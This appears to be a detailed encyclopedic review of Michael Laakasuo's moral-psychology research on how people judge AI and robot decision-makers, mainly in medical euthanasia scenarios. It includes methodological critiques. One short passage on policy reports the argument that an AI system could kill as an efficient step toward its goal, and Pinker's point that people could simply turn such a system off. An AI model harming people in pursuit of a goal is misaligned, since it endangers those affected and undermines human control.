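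In *Socio-cognitive biases in folk AI ethics and risk discourse*, Laakasuo, Herzon and colleagues (2021) trace errors in public debate about AI to the way people categorise things. They claim that people automatically sort what they meet into categories such as animal, person, plant and tool, and expect different things of each. For example, people explain a person's behaviour by beliefs and desires, and a stone's by physical forces. Nothing in the ancestral environment was both a lifeless artefact and able to act by itself, as AI is. The paper argues that people therefore treat AI as a pet, a toy, a child or a tool depending on how it looks, and form the wrong expectations of it.

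Laakasuo and colleagues argue that careful reasoning rarely corrects the mistake, because algorithms are built from conditional statements and probabilities, and people handle both badly without long training. They conclude that the public cannot be expected to understand AI or its ethical problems until education and culture supply the missing category. The rest of the article describes the tendencies that they think take its place until then.

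| Tendency | Example | What has evidence | What is conjecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing machines as feeling beings | Viewers pity a robot that someone kicks | People react to robot "abuse" with empathy | Cruelty to robots makes people crueller to each other |
| Seeing algorithms as perfectly rational | United Airlines staff did not question software that picked a passenger for removal in 2017 | People often regard algorithms as coolly rational | Trust in the software explains what the staff did |
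| "They only do what they have been programmed to do" | A DeepMind program learned Atari games from the pixels on the screen | Learning systems surprise their makers | The phrase misleads the public about risk |
| Inferring a conscious self from intelligent behaviour | People treat AI as a moral agent | People readily attribute minds to things that pursue goals | This confuses public debate about responsibility |
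| Simple reasoning from consequences | Accepting some deaths in road tests of self-driving cars | People prefer that others ride in self-sacrificing cars | Companies will be able to pay their way out of blame |
| Discounting harm done through a device | Killing by pressing a button seems better than strangling | Dilemma experiments | The same effect hides what is at stake with self-driving cars |
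| Putting safety above other values | Police software predicts where crime will occur | Cautious people are more sensitive to fear and disgust | Sellers exploit this to promote surveillance |
| Favouring one's own group | Profiling targets drug users more than financial criminals | People value their own group more | Officials block software aimed at people like themselves |
| Egocentric teleology (seeing the world as made for us) | Care robots seem good because people designed them for a purpose | Children attribute purposes to rocks | People extend their good opinion of themselves to AI |
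| Wishful thinking | AI utopias work like a promise of heaven | Hearing about benefits makes people play down risks | Utopian stories make people careless about AI |

The evidence is strongest for people's pity for robots and their double standard about self-driving cars, because researchers tested reactions to the machines themselves. In most other rows, the evidence concerns a general habit of mind, and its effect on the AI debate is extrapolated. The article is a review and includes no study of the debate itself, such as an analysis of news coverage or political speeches.

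Some of the examples are also weaker than they look. Laakasuo and colleagues concede that a rigid company hierarchy could explain why nobody intervened to help the United Airlines passenger, who lost a tooth and suffered a concussion. Their nearest evidence that cruelty to robots spreads to humans is that slaughterhouse workers report lower wellbeing than people in other "dirty" jobs, but this doesn't show how those workers treat other people.

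The article wrongly calls the button-and-strangling effect the "doctrine of double effect". That doctrine distinguishes harm someone intends from harm they merely foresee, and a killer who presses a button can intend the death as much as a strangler does. The article's Finnish version, Laakasuo, Visala and Palomäki's *Kuinka ihmismieli vääristää keskustelua tekoälyn riskeistä ja etiikasta* ("How the human mind distorts discussion of the risks and ethics of AI"), uses a better term, *välinesokeus*, roughly "instrument blindness".

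Both the Finnish and English versions report that eurozone authorities stopped a program meant to find tax evaders, and suggest that nobody would have stopped one aimed at drug users. The Finnish version cites Yanis Varoufakis for the story, who was a party to the dispute as Greece's finance minister. It also leaves out wishful thinking, counts about 13 features of thought instead of 14, and says outright that AI systems lack consciousness, while the English article says that they "are generally thought to".

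A more basic problem with the main argument is that people also have no evolved category for banks or vaccines, yet they sometimes argue about them sensibly. Some ethical questions about AI also don't require an understanding of algorithms. Laakasuo and colleagues, for example, criticise United Airlines without needing to explain how its software worked. The tendencies they list lead variously to sympathy for machines, excessive trust in them and excessive hope. Without an account of when each tendency prevails, the theory can explain almost any public reaction after the fact.

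### Policy and the 15-year warning

The article's practical advice does not depend on the evolutionary story. It calls for schools to teach how AI works, and for laws and institutions to address how algorithms are tested in different environments, because a learning system can behave unexpectedly when its surroundings change. It objects to companies using public roads as laboratories, and argues that human dignity and the rule of law should limit what anyone may do in the name of total benefit. It also says people should be expected to treat robots with respect, for people's own sake.

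They also comment briefly on harmful AI, writing that a system does not need to "desire" anyone's death for killing to be an efficient step towards its goal. In a footnote, they discuss the psychologist Steven Pinker's argument that people would not give a powerful AI obviously harmful goals and could turn it off if it misbehaved. They agree only "to the extent human institutions are willing and capable of averting conflict" and other bad social outcomes.

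Laakasuo has been much blunter about mind upload. In the 2021 interview he urged researchers to study it while they could still inform public policy, warned that "it could be too late in 15 years", and said that the world must avoid another "climate change". He said that the technology was coming and "could be the shitstorm of the century". As evidence, he said that mouse cortex had already been uploaded, and that dogs, chimpanzees and humans would follow because technology develops exponentially.

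The claim about mice was wrong in any ordinary sense of "uploaded". *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?*, published two and a half years later, describes the state of the art as a "first draft" of a digital connectome of the mouse neocortex. A connectome is a map of the connections between nerve cells. A draft of one for part of the brain is far from a working copy of a particular mouse's mind and gives no basis for predicting when a dog's mind could be uploaded. Laakasuo also gave no calculation for the 15 years. The 2018 paper argues more carefully that the ethics deserve discussion well in advance, even if the technology does not arrive within 20 years.

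Laakasuo returned to the wider subject of human enhancement in 2025. Laakasuo, Buttazzoni and Drosinou (2025), in *But does humanity have a choice?*, a two-page comment in *Physics of Life Reviews*, responded to an article by Sandra Grinschgl and colleagues on whether people should enhance their cognitive abilities. The same volume carried a reply to that article by Schleim and Quednow (2025), *What challenges remain after 25 years of the enhancement debate?*

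## Medical AI, the move to Turku and the present role, 2023 to 2026

After MOIM ended in August 2023, Laakasuo continued to compare how people judge machines and humans, now mainly in medicine. He also moved from Helsinki to Turku and then to Denmark.

Laakasuo was a University Lecturer at the University of Turku, whose staff page lists the post under economic sociology. His Frontiers profile still listed Turku as his main employer in March 2026, but by August it listed the University of Southern Denmark. He probably moved between those months, although researchers don't always update such profiles promptly. He also kept a senior researcher post at Medicum, in Helsinki's Faculty of Medicine.

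The University of Southern Denmark's *Employees in the unit* page lists Laakasuo as an associate professor in Community Psychology, a unit in the Department of Psychology. The unit studies how social structures and culture affect behaviour and wellbeing. The university's *Community Psychology* page lists prejudice, working life and political communication among the unit's research areas, but not robots or AI.

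### The NU-TECH project

On 13 June 2024, the Research Council of Finland awarded Laakasuo €550,000 for New Moralities of Intelligent Medical Technologies (NU-TECH), which runs until 2028. According to the project's Research.fi entry, he aims mainly to build a model that predicts "from first principles" how, when and why people find a medical machine's decision less acceptable than a human's decision with the same consequences. The nursing and rescue studies had no such model. Laakasuo also plans to supplement written stories with a virtual-reality environment in which participants can watch future decision-makers at work.

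*Moral psychological exploration of the asymmetry effect in AI-assisted euthanasia decisions* (2025), by Laakasuo, Kunnari and colleagues, reports eight experiments funded by the grant. Much of the work must predate the project, because the journal *Cognition* received the manuscript two days after the funding decision. Laakasuo says the work was partly inspired by Metallica's "One", a song about a maimed soldier who wants to die.

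### Turning off the ventilator

The basic story takes place in 2051. Andy has been in a coma for five years since a traffic accident, and a ventilator keeps him alive. A doctor, either human or robot, reviews the data, concludes that Andy will most likely never regain consciousness, and turns the ventilator off or keeps it on. Turning it off is a form of passive euthanasia, in which a doctor lets a patient die by withholding or withdrawing treatment. Participants responded to six statements about the decision, and the researchers averaged the answers into an approval score from 1 to 7.

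The table shows the main comparison from each experiment. A positive gap means higher approval for the human or, in the last row, for the AI that could explain itself. The abstract gives 5,837 participants in total, but the analysed samples add up to 5,785.

| Experiment | People | Comparison | Gap (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic story, English | 628 | Human or robot turns ventilator off | 0.76 | 0.48 to 1.04 |
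| Basic story, Czech | 301 | Human or robot turns ventilator off | 0.52 | 0.14 to 0.90 |
| Teams, Finnish | 285 | All-human team or team with AI turns it off | 0.57 | 0.21 to 0.94 |
| Teams, English | 401 | All-human team or team with AI turns it off | 0.77 | 0.45 to 1.08 |
| Teams, both decisions | 1,154 | Trend from all-machine to all-human team, turning it off | 0.63 | 0.40 to 0.87 |
| Conscious patient | 830 | Human or robot, four treatments together | 0.43 | 0.24 to 0.62 |
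| Competence | 1,089 | Competent human or competent robot turns it off | 0.15 | −0.07 to 0.37 |
| Explanations | 1,097 | AI that can or cannot explain its method | 0.21 | 0.05 to 0.36 |

In the first two experiments, people approved less of the robot for turning the ventilator off, but the researchers detected no difference when the doctor kept it on. The Czech result is notable because the researchers recruited some participants at science fiction conventions, where one might expect people to like robots.

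In the team experiments, a senior physician or an AI recommended turning the ventilator off, and a junior physician or a robot reviewed the recommendation and decided. In the first two, the all-machine team scored 0.81 points lower than the all-human team among Finns and 1.04 lower among English speakers. When an AI advised and a human decided, the gaps were about 0.3 and 0.5, judging from the published figures. The Finnish sample was too small to distinguish a gap of 0.3 from zero, so the evidence that people object even to an AI adviser comes from the English speakers. Because the Finns never rated a decision to keep the ventilator on, their answers also can't show whether the penalty depends on the decision.

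In the largest team experiment, everyone rated both endings. Laakasuo and colleagues report that people approved equally of keeping the ventilator on, whoever advised it and whoever decided, because approval was flat across the four teams. However, their other statistics imply a small preference for human decision-makers even when the ventilator stayed on (t ≈ 2, p ≈ 0.04). The trend test missed this preference because a slight tendency to favour AI advisers cancelled it out. The analysis also treated each person's two ratings as if they came from different people, so borderline p-values in this experiment deserve little weight either way.

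### A patient who asks to die

In the next story, an elderly, terminally ill man feels that he is suffocating and repeatedly asks his doctor for help. The doctor is either a human called Roger or a robot called Roger-X. Depending on the version, the doctor never starts the respirator, removes it, gives pain relief that kills the patient as a side effect, or deeply sedates him in order to end his life.

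The abstract says that the human-robot gap disappeared when doctors gave a lethal injection or removed a respirator at the patient's request. AlphaGalileo's press release, *People accept euthanasia decisions made by AIs less than those made by humans*, says the same about requested deaths such as those by lethal injection. The paper's results contradict this. The gap was statistically significant for three of the four treatments and not significant for removing the respirator. The three included lethal sedation, which was also the treatment people approved of least when a robot gave it.

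Even that exception is weak. The estimate for removing the respirator still favoured the human by 0.29 points, with a confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.70. That range includes zero, but it also includes the 0.52 from the Czech experiment. In the main analysis, the interaction between the type of doctor and the treatment was not significant, so there is no good evidence that the gap varied between treatments at all. (After looking at the data, the researchers dropped one of the six statements because it behaved oddly, and used the other five for the later comparisons.)

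Laakasuo takes the result to mean that patient autonomy is central to whether people accept medical AI. But this patient differs from Andy in age, illness and suffering, as well as in being awake and asking to die. As a better test, Laakasuo and colleagues suggest that future studies add a do-not-resuscitate statement or the family's consent to the story. Changing only that detail could show whether knowing the patient's wishes closes the gap.

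### Competence, explanations and mediation

The gap may arise because people assume robots are bad doctors. To test this, the researchers described the doctor either as precise and admired by colleagues or as constantly making mistakes. When both doctors were described as competent, the gap for turning the ventilator off shrank to a statistically insignificant 0.15 points. This is the main evidence for the paper's claim that perceived incompetence partly explains the gap.

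In the same experiment, people approved more of a competent human's decision to keep the ventilator on than of a competent robot's, by 0.47 points. The basic story had shown no gap for this decision. Competence raised approval of robots and humans by similar amounts overall (p = 0.31 for the difference), so it did not detectably reduce the robot's general disadvantage. For competent doctors, the gap had moved from turning the ventilator off to keeping it on, and an assumption that robots are incompetent does not explain the shift.

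The final experiment had only AI doctors. Some told readers that their method was easy to explain and described it, for instance as a decision tree. Others used a method such as a deep neural network and said why it was hard to explain. Readers also learned the accuracy of the AI's past predictions, which ranged from 77% to 97%. The explanations raised perceived explainability from 48 to 79 on the researchers' scale, but approval by only 0.21 points. Laakasuo and colleagues calculate that an extra 12 percentage points of accuracy would make up for a method that nobody can explain.

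Explaining how an algorithm works seems to do little for people who want a robot's reasons, as the residents in the nursing study did, perhaps because such an explanation isn't a moral reason for letting someone die. The experiment also had no human doctor for comparison, so it cannot show that poor explainability causes any of the human-robot gap.

Researchers often divide an effect into parts with mediation analysis, which this paper does not use. In the simplest version, c = c′ + ab. Here c would be the total change in approval when a robot replaces the human, a the change in perceived competence, and b the change in approval for each point of perceived competence among doctors of the same type. The part that perceived competence does not account for is c′. If a robot seemed one point less competent and each point went with 0.3 points more approval, competence would account for 0.3 points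 of the gap in approval.

Random assignment gives a sound estimate of a, but not of b, because people who dislike a decision may call the doctor incompetent as a result, which would inflate b. Laakasuo and colleagues avoided this problem by specifying competence in the story, and showed that it affects approval. But their method can't show how much competence readers assume a robot has when the story doesn't specify it, which is needed to explain the gap in the basic story.

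### Why the existing theories do not fit

The researchers registered their plans for all eight studies in advance, but they call the results exploratory because "none of our hypotheses held true consistently". They argue that most theories of moral judgment were built to explain how people judge each other and do poorly at explaining how people judge machines. They also repeat the objection that Bigman and Gray's theory about machines' lack of a full mind implies lower approval of every decision. "Algorithm aversion", a common term for distrust of automated decisions, names the problem without explaining it. Neither idea predicts that approval will depend on how many machines are in the chain of command or on whether the patient has asked to die.

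The results also count against the explanation that best fitted the earlier experiments, that people penalise robots for bad decisions but not for good ones. In the basic story, people generally preferred turning the ventilator off, but that was the decision they rated lower when a robot made it. The English figures imply that they preferred it by nearly 0.9 points with a human doctor and by only about 0.1 with a robot.

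An anonymous reviewer proposed a simpler explanation, which the paper includes. Turning off a ventilator is irreversible, whereas a doctor who keeps a patient alive can still change the decision later. If people trust a robot's prognosis less, they have good reason to want it to be cautious, even without a special moral rule for machines. This is the most convincing explanation in the paper, though it does not explain why people penalized the competent robot for keeping the ventilator on. Researchers could test it by having the same panel of human specialists make the prognosis in every version, so that only the decision-maker changes.

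The evidence against a general aversion to machines is also weaker than the paper suggests. Robots received a penalty of 0.18 standard deviations in one model that pooled the experiments comparing humans with machines, plus a further 0.14 when they turned off life support or helped a patient to die. If the model used the 0-and-1 coding that the paper describes, the 0.18 penalty applies to all their other decisions. But a simpler pooled analysis found slightly higher approval for machines than for humans when they kept life support on. The data therefore don't settle whether people object to robot doctors in general or only to some of their decisions.

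### An independent test from Hong Kong

Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*, found no penalty for a robot in a sacrificial dilemma. They surveyed 1,002 US adults about a runaway mine train carrying four miners. Someone can divert it onto a side rail, where it will kill one miner instead. Each participant judged one of four agents:

| Who the participants judged | Diverting the train is permissible | The agent should do it |
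|---|---|---|
| A repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| A robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| A robot, with its programmers mentioned | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| The engineers who program the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

Answers about the repairman and the robot did not differ significantly on either question, which resembles the 2021 result for Asimo. With about 250 people in each group, though, the survey could have missed a gap of several percentage points. Chen and Xie also asked what the agent may or should do, while Laakasuo's group asked people to rate a decision already taken, so both sets of results can be right.

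Mentioning the programmers made more difference, reducing the share who thought the robot should divert the train by 10.4 percentage points (p = 0.008). Chen and Xie conclude that people apply stricter moral rules when they notice the humans behind a machine. The Helsinki rescue study suggests the opposite, because people penalised the drone only when it could think for itself. The story in that study mentioned a program but drew no attention to the people who wrote it, which may explain the difference. If Chen and Xie are right, naming the company that built Andy's robot doctor should further lower approval of the robot turning off the ventilator.

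### Collaborators and other research

Several members of the Helsinki group worked on the euthanasia paper. Palomäki had moved to the Finnish Institute for Health and Welfare, Kunnari and Koverola were still in Helsinki, and Drosinou had posts in Helsinki and Turku. Sundvall was not an author. Newer collaborators included Kathryn Francis at Leeds, Ivar Hannikainen and Paolo Buttazzoni at Granada, and Robin Kopecký and Michaela Jirout Košová in Czechia.

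Laakasuo has also returned to studying gambling. His University of Turku publication page lists a 2024 article in *Addiction* which argues that "return to player" figures, the average share of stakes that a game pays back, are misleading and often incorrect. A 2025 paper links intelligence and personality to the house money effect, people's tendency to take bigger risks with money they have just won.

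Another 2025 paper reports that reminders of people's connection to nature and to each other strengthen environmental attitudes, and a second relates those attitudes to HEXACO, the personality inventory used in the poker research. Laakasuo has also written with Suvi Hyökki on the moral aspects of digital healthcare systems.
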